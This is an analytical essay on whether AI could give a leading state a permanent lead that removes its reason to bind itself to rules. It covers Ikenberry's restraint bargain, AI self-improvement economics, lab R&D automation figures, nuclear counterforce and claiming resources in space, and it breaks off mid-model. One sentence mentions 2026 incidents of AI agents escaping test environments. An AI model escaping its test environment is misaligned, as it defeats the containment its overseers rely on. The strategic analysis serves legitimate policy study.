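# Would a leading state still bind itself to rules if AI could make its lead permanent?

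## The bargain in which a leading state binds itself

Strategic restraint is a policy in which a powerful state accepts limits on how it uses its power in order to win the cooperation of weaker ones. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) made it the centre of a theory of how states build international order. In the theory, one state has come out far ahead of the rest, usually because it has just won a great war. The others ask it to join institutions in which it would have to consult them, follow common trade rules and promise to defend them. Nobody could force it to join, but Ikenberry argues that it gains by doing so, partly because its lead will fade while the rules will stay.

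Some forecasts hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give one state a permanent lead. Such a state would no longer have a reason to bind itself as insurance against later weakness. How much this would weaken the case for restraint depends on whether the other reasons for restraint rely on that one.

In this section, the leader is the state that is ahead, and the weaker states are the others. The leader binds itself when it accepts rules or institutions that limit its future use of power. It has locked in rules that favour it if they keep working after its power has shrunk. Like most writers in his field, Ikenberry treats a state as a single actor with its own aims, although a government, an army and an electorate may want different things.

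### Three choices after a victory

A major war destroys the old rules and changes which states are strong. The winner gains what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power and has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states, bringing its army home and leaving them to their disputes. Or it can try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that the others accept.

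The last is hard because the first two are possible. Weaker states have reason to fear both domination and abandonment, and reassuring them about one can make them fear the other more. A leader that stations troops among them shows that it intends to stay, but also gains the means to bully them. If it keeps its distance, it cannot easily bully them, but they cannot rely on it. An institution can address both fears, because a treaty can commit the leader to stay and set rules for how and when it may act.

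The leader therefore strikes a bargain with the weaker states. It gives up some of what it could take immediately, and they consent to an order that suits it. Ikenberry describes this as a trade of short-term gains for longer-term ones. The bargain has a downside for the weaker states too, since it entangles them further with the state they fear.

The model for this bargain is a domestic constitution. The party that wins an election governs but cannot abolish the next election, so the losing party can accept defeat without risking everything. In Ikenberry's terms, a constitution limits the "returns to power", meaning what an actor can gain from being stronger than others. He writes that stable orders "have low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in Alex Roland's 2003 review of his book).

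Ikenberry was writing against neorealism, which explains international order by the distribution of power. In neorealists' view, either states balance one another through shifting alliances, or one dominant state keeps order with threats and rewards. Ikenberry agrees that differences in power create the problem but denies that they determine its solution. He had already made this point in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry, 1998), where he criticized neorealists for expecting the Western alliances to fade once the Soviet threat had gone.

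### The settlement of 1945

Ikenberry finds that leading states turned to binding institutions in 1815, more ambitiously in 1919, and most fully in 1945. The Second World War had badly weakened the European great powers, and he judges that no earlier war of such consequence had left one state so dominant. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the way in founding the Bretton Woods institutions, which dealt with currencies and international lending, the United Nations, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a mutual defence alliance. It also signed a security treaty with Japan and formed other alliances in Asia. Britain, the leading power of the nineteenth century, had made much less use of institutions.

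*Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) describes two exchanges in these arrangements. In the first, the United States gave its European and Asian partners military protection and access to American markets, technology and supplies, and they gave it diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the second, the partners accepted American leadership, and the United States agreed to follow the rules and consult them in making decisions. Only the second exchange involves self-binding in the strict sense, because a leader can provide protection and market access in return for support without limiting itself.

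Even in Ikenberry's account, it is unclear how tightly the United States bound itself. He writes that it tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", but the institutions still set some limits on it.

The Cold War makes the example even harder to interpret, because fear of the Soviet Union gave Western European governments a reason to accept American leadership, and Americans a reason to stay in Europe, whatever the institutions contributed. Ikenberry concedes in *After Victory* that this makes the institutions' effect in those years hard to judge. In 2005 he added that without the Cold War a formal Atlantic alliance might not have emerged as it did, though he thought some security tie between Europe and the United States would probably have followed anyway.

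The political scientist Charles Glaser (2019) objects that the concept of a liberal international order focuses on relations among members and neglects relations between members and outsiders. The objection applies to the 1945 settlement, because the Soviet Union, the one state able to challenge the United States, stood outside the American alliances. The settlement is therefore good evidence about how a leader can reassure its allies, but much weaker evidence about whether it would bind itself towards a rival.

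### Five premises

Ikenberry does not number the steps of his argument, but it needs five premises.

1. The leader's advantage will erode. It is at its strongest just after the war, and the others will recover.
2. Rules outlast the power that produced them. States go on following them after the leader has lost the strength to impose them.
3. Consent is cheaper than coercion. States that accept an order cost less to keep in it than states that would leave if they could.
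4. Weaker states will accept the rules because their losses under them are limited and temporary.
5. Democracies can make the promise credible. Other states can believe a democratic leader when it undertakes to restrain itself.

The idea that rules last comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that studies how early choices narrow later ones. Over time, officials, firms and armed forces adapt to an institution, so that replacing it becomes harder than keeping it. Ikenberry uses "path dependence" to mean that an arrangement tends to persist until a new shock disturbs it, and "increasing returns" to mean that it becomes more valuable to its users the longer they use it. He calls such institutions "sticky" and thinks they are stickier between democracies than between other states.

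Ikenberry's reasons for trusting democracies are practical and don't depend on democracies being kinder than other states. Many people take part in making American foreign policy, and they do much of it in public, so other governments get fewer surprises. Foreign governments also have what he calls "voice opportunities", meaning they can press their case in Washington before a decision is made. It is harder to say whether this openness would be enough to make a much stronger state's promise believable, and a state's form of government does not determine its policy. Randall Schweller, a sharp critic of Ikenberry, points out that the United States was a democracy both when it was isolationist and when it was not.

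The premise about limited losses also concerns how long an advantage lasts. Ikenberry writes about what actors may do with "momentary advantages", and says that losers can accept a loss that does not "give the winners a permanent advantage". The losers of an election are reassured because the constitution restrains the winner and because the winner may lose next time. Weaker states in a postwar settlement have both kinds of reassurance if the leader's power is going to shrink.

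But the expectation of decline also gives the weaker states a reason to refuse. If the leader will be weaker in twenty years, they might gain by waiting for a better deal. Ikenberry himself raises this difficulty as one of the puzzles of 1945. His answer is that the weaker states fear domination and abandonment in the present. A government that doubts it will be safe for the next ten years will not hold out for better terms in twenty. So the bargain requires a leader that looks far ahead and weaker states with urgent needs.

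### Two reasons for the leader to agree

The phrase "conserving power" covers two gains for the leader, and the difference between them matters a good deal once the lead is in question.

One benefit to the leader is protection in the future. In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller 2002), an exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book, the political scientist Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry's argument that the leader begins the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base", and that institutions let it go on drawing benefits for longer than its power alone would allow. The leader accepts rules while it is strong and benefits from them after it weakens. Ikenberry applied this argument to the United States in 2005, when he urged it to build institutions for a time "after unipolarity", when it would no longer be the only superpower. He had the growing strength of China and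 India in mind.

The other gain is an immediate saving on enforcement. A leader that governs by force has to pay for garrisons, threats, bribes and surveillance of resentful subjects. In a late passage that Nau also quotes, *After Victory* describes states seeking a "legitimate order", meaning one that weaker states accept as rightful, to reduce their need to coerce. This gain does not depend on the leader expecting to decline, because even a leader certain of permanent strength would prefer to spend less on maintaining it.

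Part of the saving comes from preventing resistance. In a separate article, *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, Ikenberry (2001) distinguishes three kinds of order under a dominant state. In an order of coercive domination, the weaker states would overthrow the leader if they had the means. In an order of converging interests, they accept the leader because it provides something they want, such as protection from a neighbour. In an order of rules, real limits on the leader make it less threatening, so the others have less to gain from "balancing", or joining forces against it. He adds that in a highly coercive order the weaker states may be unable to balance at all. A leader in that position would save less by discouraging resistance, because the resistance could not succeed anyway.

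Some invented numbers show how the two gains differ. Suppose a dominating leader takes 10 units of benefit a year and spends 3 on enforcement, which leaves it 7, while a leader that accepts rules takes 6 and spends 1, which leaves it 5. By binding itself, the leader gives up 2 units a year while its lead lasts. Suppose also that after its decline the leader gets 4 units a year if favourable rules are in place and 1 if they are not, so having bound itself gains it 3 units a year. If the lead lasts twenty years, the leader gives up 40 units and needs about fourteen years of decline under the rules to recover them. The wait is longer if it values distant years less than near ones, as governments usually do. In this example, binding can be worthwhile only because of the protection after decline, since the 2 units a year saved on enforcement don't make up for the 4 units of benefit given up.

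If enforcement under domination uses up 6 units a year instead of 3, the dominating leader keeps 4, less than the 5 it would have under rules. It is then better off binding itself from the first year, whether or not its lead ever ends.

Ikenberry does not quantify either gain. He calls an imperial style of American rule "too costly" and says that its supporters overestimate American power. That is a judgement about the burden of enforcement, and it could change with the means of enforcement. The value of protection depends on how soon the leader expects to decline and whether the rules will survive the decline, while the value of the saving depends on how much resistance weaker states can offer and how expensive it is to put down.

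### A larger lead and the wish to bind

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry argues that the more extreme the disparity of power after a war, the greater the leading state's "capacity" to lock in a favourable order, because it is better placed to exchange restraint for agreement and to give up gains now for gains later. When he discusses incentives in the same passage, he refers to the weaker states, which want institutions more because they have more to fear from a stronger leader. The mechanism he describes therefore does not show that a state will want to bind itself more the further ahead it is.

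He also says that disparities of power help shape leading states' incentives as well as their capacities, and later that 1945 gave leader and weaker states alike their most pronounced incentives to settle. But the factors he lists are the greater American capacity to make bargains and the eagerness of European governments to accept them. These explain how the United States could get a deal, but they do not show that an extra margin of strength made American officials want limits on themselves.

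A larger lead may even make a state less willing to bind itself, although a state far ahead could get the best terms for doing so. Such a state may expect to need protection only in the distant future, and may be able to coerce others with little effort. A state only slightly ahead can expect to need protection soon, and coercing states nearly as strong as itself would take great effort.

Ikenberry's theory can answer this by again assuming that the leader expects to decline. A leader at its peak that foresees its own decline has reason to settle now, because its large lead gets it better terms than it could get later. Without the expected decline, a state with a very large lead has every opportunity to lock in rules but no reason to hurry, at least for the sake of protection.

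### Whether institutions restrain the strong

The bargain also needs rules that hold when a strong state would rather break them. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review essay, Schweller (2001) called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that binding institutions effectively limit a dominant state. Schweller is a realist, so he expects power and interest to explain most of what states do.

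Schweller, as Nau quotes him, argues that institutions cannot restrain the states that most need restraining. If an institution is an instrument of strong states, it can bind only weaker ones. If it is independent of strong states, it lacks the power to bind them. Schweller then has to explain why America's allies did not combine against it after the Soviet collapse, and he points to American intentions. Given the country's record, he argues, the industrial democracies had no reason to expect it to use its power malignly, and their institutions lasted because of the peace among them, rather than the reverse.

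The objection weakens the bargain for both sides. Weaker states have little reason to rely on the leader's promise today, since the leader can break it whenever it likes. The leader also has little reason to count on the rules for protection later, because by then some other state will be strong, and on Schweller's reasoning the old rules will not bind that state either. Schweller cites the realist Robert Gilpin, who holds that institutions serve the dominant state that sets them up after a great war and weaken as rising powers begin to challenge that state. If Gilpin is right, the rules stop protecting the leader at about the time it loses its lead.

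Robert Jervis of Columbia University offered a defence in the same exchange. He granted that institutions are too weak to hold back a major power whose leaders have decided that their interests require breaking the rules. But he argued that institutions have their influence earlier, by shaping what a state wants and what it can do when it decides. His best example is Germany. He thought it has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies consulted about nuclear policy, had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. German leaders in a later crisis would have to act without nuclear weapons because their predecessors had not built any. Trade rules can work in a similar way. The postwar General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lowered tariffs, which increased trade and, in turn, the number of people at home who wanted more of it.

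The German example is encouraging for Ikenberry's claim that institutions will protect a fading leader, because a defeated state grew rich again and stayed inside arrangements that its former conqueror had designed. But Jervis admitted that the policy was essentially American and that the alliance was its instrument, so the example does not cleanly separate the effect of the institution from that of American power. He also conceded that institutions change the United States less than they change Europeans, because its strength and its distance from other great powers let it resist them. If he is right, rules change a leader's behaviour later and less than that of other states.

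Schweller replied that a claim like this is very hard to disprove, since a defender can answer every breach of the rules by saying that there would otherwise have been more. He proposed a test. If institutions change what states want, states should break the rules less and less often over time, even while the dominant state is declining. If they break them more often as it declines, the institutions were responsible for little of the earlier compliance. The test requires a leader in clear decline, which the United States was not in 2002, so it could not yet support either side.

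Ikenberry did not take part in that exchange. His closest thing to a reply is in the preface to *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), where he separates two versions of his claim. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so thoroughly into institutions and alliances that it could not get free. In the weaker version, a president could try to break away but would not want to, and the country would be punished if he did. Ikenberry says the George W. Bush administration did try, and "may well have paid a price" before it retreated in its last years. He returned to the problem in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), by which time the Trump administration had also attacked the postwar order.

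The strong version looks hard to defend after that, and giving it up concedes a good part of Schweller's point, because a leader that can walk out is not bound in the usual sense. The weaker version survives. A leader still has reason to keep its word because other states can respond to broken rules by refusing it bases, withholding cooperation, or drawing closer to its rivals. How much these penalties matter depends on how much the leader still needs the states that impose them.

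## What a permanent lead would be, and whether AI could give one

Ikenberry's bargain depends on the leader expecting its advantage to erode. Forecasters who think AI could change that expectation may mean that the leading state will be far ahead, that it will keep pulling away, that it could defeat everyone else, or that nobody will ever catch it. Only the last claim contradicts Ikenberry's premise, and it does not follow from the others.

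### Four kinds of lead

A large lead is a wide gap at a given moment. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. It uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a large lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which Aschenbrenner credits with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. But being ahead of Iraq did not make American weapons improve any faster.

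A self-reinforcing lead widens because being ahead speeds further progress, and it can start very small. If a country's economy is 5% larger than its rival's and grows a little faster as a result, its lead is already self-reinforcing, but it may take decades before the country can make its rival do anything.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to get its way against all others and keep doing so. In the best-known definition, from 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). He does not say how long the domination must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition by Coates, which adds the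 ability "to sustain that position indefinitely".

Coates's addition comes close to making permanence part of the meaning of a decisive advantage. Under a strict reading, a temporary decisive advantage is a contradiction. Yet Patell and Guest, who write about how the United States might reassure its adversaries, allow that those adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, perhaps because they hope to catch up in AI or find strengths elsewhere.

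A decisive advantage is easier to distinguish from a permanent lead if it is defined as an ability, which its holder may or may not use. A state might be able to hold all others down for as long as it chose but decide not to, and it would lose the advantage once they rebuilt. The usual comparison is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, though it is doubtful that the monopoly was ever decisive.

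Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), draws a further distinction relevant to enforcement. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any adversary. A state with an overwhelming strategic advantage can also achieve them with negligible losses to itself. A leader could therefore be sure of winning any confrontation and still find confrontations damaging, because they divert resources, interrupt trade and perhaps put some of its cities at risk.

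A lead is permanent if its erosion rate, the chance that the leader loses it in any given year, is zero or so close to zero that planners ignore it. At a rate of 10%, the leader has about a 12% chance of still being ahead after twenty years. At 1% the chance is 82%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. A government planning for twenty years could reasonably treat a lead with a 0.1% erosion rate as permanent, although that lead has only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

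A lead can be permanent without being decisive. One state might always produce twice as much as its rival, while the rival still had an army strong enough to keep it safe.

A state's lead erodes partly because others catch up and partly because of changes at home, where rulers die, their successors want other things, and officials stop obeying. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, could remove much of the domestic danger. Digital systems can keep exact copies of their goals, check the copies against each other and correct errors, so an institution run by AI might pursue the same aims for millions of years. Their claim is about what would be possible, and they apply it to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up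 and have equipped to defend itself. The argument is a reason to think that a lead could last once it was complete, but it doesn't show how one state would complete it.

### How a lead in AI could feed itself

The usual argument starts with AI that does AI research. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and researchers keep finding methods that need less of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms produce more capable AI on the same chips, that AI finds better algorithms sooner, and the cycle repeats.

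Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues' test holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and measures how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the speed of further discovery. If the speed rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it rises by less, progress slows down.

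The total has two parts:

total = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% directly and also makes the AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by another 0.8%. The 1% gain then speeds up discovery by 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8% in total, so progress slows unless someone adds researchers or chips. If the AI became a better researcher, so that each 1% of capability added 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1% and progress would speed up by itself.

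Even then, progress might not speed up for long. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then reducing that process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speed-up a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

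The effects of AI would then spread from research to industry and weapons. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military development into less than a decade, while robots that build more robots raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. A firm or country that earns more from AI can also buy more chips and use them to earn still more.

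These later steps may not follow from the first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. AI may improve quickly in software, mathematics and other tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, but slowly in messier work. A weapon has to pass tests in the physical world, and a factory needs land, power and parts. A state could have a fast-growing lead in algorithms for some time before it had much of a lead in anything its neighbours feared.

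### A six-month lag under two kinds of growth

Whether a small lead matters depends heavily on the shape of growth. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one half a year behind the other, and neither copies from nor interferes with the other.

If capability grows exponentially, doubling every year, and the follower is half a year behind, the leader has 2^t at time t and the follower has 2^(t − 0.5). The ratio between them is always 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Faster growth with the same lag makes the ratio larger but still constant. If capability doubled every four months, half a year would be one and a half doublings, and the ratio would be about 2.8.

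Now suppose that growth speeds up, following the formula 1/(T − t). The growth rate at any moment equals the level already reached, so a country that has twice as much grows at twice the rate. If T is 10, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the third fifteen months. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula goes to infinity at t = 10. If the leader is at 1/(10 − t) and the follower is at 1/(10.5 − t), the ratio between them is 1 + 0.5/(10 − t).

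| Time (years) | Leader | Follower | Ratio, hyperbolic growth | Ratio, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 1.67 | 6.0 | 1.41 |

Under hyperbolic growth, the lead looks modest for nine years and becomes enormous in the tenth, although the follower is never more than six months behind.

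Nothing physical goes to infinity, so growth must slow at some limit. Suppose the limit is 10, which the leader reaches at t = 9.9. The leader then stops growing, and the ratio falls from 6 to 1 over the next half year as the follower catches up at t = 10.4. A higher limit raises the peak ratio but doesn't make the lead last longer. With a limit of 100, the ratio peaks at 51, and the follower still catches up half a year later.

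A lead can therefore reinforce itself and grow very large, but still be brief. In this model it lasts exactly as long as the original lag, unless the leader uses the time to stop the follower. Aschenbrenner accepts that the time might be short but thinks it could be enough. If AI improved very rapidly, he writes, a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, which might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking them.

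### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In the Forethought essay, Davidson applies the same arithmetic to whole economies to ask whether the leading country in AI could reach a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Under exponential growth, it could not do so through growth alone. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will stay eight times as large.

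AGI could change this if it automated physical as well as mental work, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would become hyperbolic, with the largest economy growing fastest and eventually accounting for more than 99% of world output. (In the table, a follower that starts about 5% smaller than the leader is equivalent to one that starts six months late.) Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

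He then tests the argument against several objections. The most basic is that countries that trade grow together, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded among itself, it would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks this is possible. He reckons that a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring the American share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

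No country can make everything it needs. Making advanced chips involves companies in many countries, and a state that cut itself off would have to reinvent some of the steps they carry out. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would then stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. He thinks it more likely that the leader would separate gradually, or use its ability to walk away to negotiate a trade deal that preserves its growth advantage.

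The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones by adopting existing technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI might strengthen this effect. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in German factories to build better robots. American companies would compete to sell that service, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The new robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. It would also have to shut out fellow democracies, which many Americans would dislike.

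Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort could come from a bloc of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian states behind, or from a small group that had seized power. A divided government with competing companies would find it difficult.

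One commenter disagreed, in a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that once AI systems do the research, no human will hold the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit, and secrets will be easier to keep in an industry of AI systems than in one of people. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it started months or years ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. The point about spies is a good one for research secrets, but it does less to answer Davidson's German factory, where the technology spreads because someone sells it. It also assumes that the AI systems will reliably follow their instructions, which looks less safe after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments.

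### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The self-reinforcing story holds only if AI contributes strongly to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI's contribution is strong enough yet. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year in the data they use. The second is how much algorithmic efficiency raises the index, which they put at about 6.5. The third is how much an extra point on the index raises research productivity, which almost nobody has measured. It must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% a point, for the product to exceed 1.

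To see whether the condition is being met, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a company survey, Anthropic staff said a recent model had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% the condition requires. To meet it, researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

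The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study that covered only the first stage of training, but they also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole process has been improving tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and the condition would already hold. Other changes would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the formula assumes, each unit of it is producing less progress. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9% to rise, since newer models have helped researchers far more per step than early ones did. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not happening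 now, but that they cannot rule one out in the near future.

Evidence from inside the companies is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other findings that Anthropic published in 2026. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and by April 2026 Anthropic's best model was making better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. In September Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

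More code does not mean proportionally more progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that people have to review the code Claude writes, and this review has become the bottleneck.

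Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a job instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the whole job gets done only twice as fast. If the 26% that Claude led were a share of working time, and AI cut that time to nothing, research would go about a third faster. The comparison is crude because AI also helps with work it does not lead. But it shows how an index can be high while research speeds up only modestly, and how research could speed up sharply if AI took over the reviewing.

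It is hard for outsiders to check any of this, because the available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It warned that staff surveys about AI speed-up are hard to calibrate, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

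### How far behind the others are

If a lead can last no longer than the lag that produced it, the size of the lag matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models overall. The UK government's AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

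These figures compare models, and the gap between states could be wider or narrower. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States. But either country may have better models that it has not released. A state also needs chips to run a model at scale. If two countries had the same model but one could run a hundred times as many copies, that country would have an advantage in research and in war.

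The measured lag also depends on how much the leader shares. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a single graph of performance against computing effort, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Selling access to a model also lets others train on its answers. If American companies stopped publishing their methods and selling access, the lag might grow, or it might shrink if followers stole what they could no longer copy.

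Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claims for a decisive lead, but he also takes theft very seriously. In 2024 he thought American companies were on course to have an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having ten or even a hundred times more compute. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms, or steal a finished model and use it to start its own rapid improvement. Delaney similarly argues that if a follower can still steal models deep into a period of rapid progress, there may never be a large lead.

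Chips are harder to steal than software, and Delaney thinks that China's shortage of compute could keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster for very large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5 times. A stolen method would therefore probably be worth more to a country with plenty of chips.

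In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not expect the shortage to last. China had shown that it could make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it had also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. His judgement is now two years old, and he stressed that nobody knew how many such chips China could produce. But a determined state could overcome the obstacle he described by spending more.

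### Surviving nuclear forces

A decisive advantage has to work against every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. According to Patell and Guest, the leader must reduce the harm it expects from a retaliatory strike to below an unacceptably disastrous level. They cite Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani for the view that this would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions at once. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not give a state a decisive advantage.

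An invented example shows why the conditions are so demanding. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 30. If the leader's missile defences stop 90% of those, three still arrive and may destroy three cities. To bring the expected number of arriving warheads below 0.1, the attack and the defences would each have to be about 99% effective, which would leave an expected 0.06. The leader would also have to trust those figures before it had used the system in a war. A single mistaken assumption, such as that it had found every submarine, could make many of the estimates wrong at once.

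Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a state disable a rival's nuclear forces. He imagines sensors that find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In his view, a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". He admits that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow things down.

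Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it. A state can isolate its nuclear control systems from outside networks to keep hackers out. He thinks an attempt to jam missile launchers with tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving potentially dozens of warheads ready to launch in retaliation.

The disagreement is about how long the lead lasts. Delaney's argument is strongest soon after superintelligence appears, when the leader has new designs but few new machines. Most of Aschenbrenner's examples also need an industrial boom, and so a lead that lasts for years. A rival with missiles from the 2020s might struggle for decades to deter a state whose economy was a hundred times larger, as long as the gap stayed that wide.

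Nuclear weapons also protect only some of what a state values. A rival with a secure arsenal can make conquest too dangerous, but it cannot use the arsenal to win back markets or stop its allies from moving closer to a richer leader. A state might therefore build a lasting economic lead even if a nuclear-armed rival kept it from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

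If rivals are only months behind, the lead lasts only months unless the leader uses that time to extend it. According to Delaney, a state with a sufficiently large lead could do this directly, by interfering with its adversaries' AI development while it built up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. This would slow the erosion of its lead. But the leader would have to be able to act against its adversaries without ruinous retaliation, so their surviving nuclear forces are an obstacle here too.

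Davidson suggests how a country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in resources without attacking anyone. He expects growth to stop eventually, when countries reach the limits of technology, and the followers to catch up after that, as in the arithmetic above. But only about a billionth of the sun's energy falls on the Earth, which leaves far more to claim in space. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources to use it on. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the resources. He also points out that other states would see what was happening and might not allow it.

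If rivals lag by four to seven months, the leader would have to build an industry in space before they had the same technology, which would require factories that multiply in weeks. Davidson thinks physical industry might double that quickly at the limits of technology, but he estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period soon after AGI. He has since added that it could be shorter if a burst of software progress came first. At one doubling a year, a leader six months ahead would expand its industry by about 40% before the follower caught up in technology.

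## What is left of the incentive if the lead cannot erode

In *Democracy, Institutions, and American Restraint*, his chapter in the 2002 volume *America Unrivaled*, Ikenberry describes binding institutions as an investment that a leading state makes in its own future. If the state expects to stay on top for the foreseeable future, he writes, "the incentive to conserve its power will disappear". In 2005 he set a stricter condition, writing that the United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitments only if its officials thought that their country would be the sole superpower forever.

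Many leads would last for the foreseeable future without lasting forever. A simple model shows how the incentive fades between the two conditions.

### A model of the leader's choice

The model is an illustration and does not come from Ikenberry's work. It has five quantities:

- c is what the leader gives up in each year that it is ahead, because the rules stop it from using its full strength.
- e is what it saves on enforcement in each of those years, because the others consent.
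- g is what the rules protect in each year after it has lost its lead.
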